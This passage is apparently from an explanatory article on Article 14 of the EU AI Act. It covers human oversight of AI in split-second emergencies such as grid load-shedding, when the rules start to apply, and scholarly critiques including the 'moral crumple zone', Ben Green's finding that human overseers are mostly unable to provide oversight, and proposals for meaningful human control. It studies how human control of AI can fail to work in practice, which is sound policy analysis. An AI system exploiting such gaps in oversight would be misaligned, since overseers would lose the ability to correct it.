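The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require a person to intervene at every moment, and it usually does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule does not apply to some police and border work.

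The AI Act therefore relies on a general test of proportionality, whereas the American directive names an emergency in which the machine may act first. An AI system might, for example, cut off part of an electricity network within a fraction of a second to prevent a wider blackout. Nobody can override that decision before it takes effect, but an engineer can afterwards reconnect the customers, change the settings or switch the system off. These controls should satisfy a requirement that is "proportionate". A strict reader could object that Article 14 also gives overseers the power to override the system "in any particular situation", and courts have not settled the question.

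The article will not apply directly to most emergencies in cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules. The European Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new safety rules for them. Automation that only follows rules written by people also falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including safety components in electricity supply. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028.

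### Oversight that nobody can perform in time

Critics object that duties like these can protect the machine's makers more than the public. In a 2016 conference paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs damage to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs it to protect the system's reputation. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447.

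Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide it. He argued that such policies can also make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because an official is supposed to correct it. His evidence comes mainly from decisions such as whether to release a defendant, where the official usually has much longer than a few seconds, so the objection should be even stronger in a fast emergency.

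Defenders can reply that Article 14 puts the design duty on the supplier. If an overseer has no time to understand the system's output, the supplier may have broken the law, even if the overseer did nothing wrong. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed conditions for effective oversight, including the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation and suitable intentions. A regulator could use these conditions to reject oversight that exists only on paper.

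In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defended a form of human control that does not depend on the operator's reactions. They argued that a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant human reasons, and if someone involved in designing or using it understands it and accepts responsibility for what it does. An automatic brake could meet both conditions without anyone touching the pedal. This standard is more realistic than requiring a driver to supervise a two-second stop, but it is harder to check, because nearly every company will claim that its product responds to the right reasons.

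Green proposes a rule that is easier to check. An agency could use human oversight to justify a system only after showing evidence that people can perform that oversight. For emergencies, this would mean timing trained crews on realistic false alarms as well as real attacks. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to do so, but such a trial might have revealed beforehand that they could not tell when the machine was wrong.
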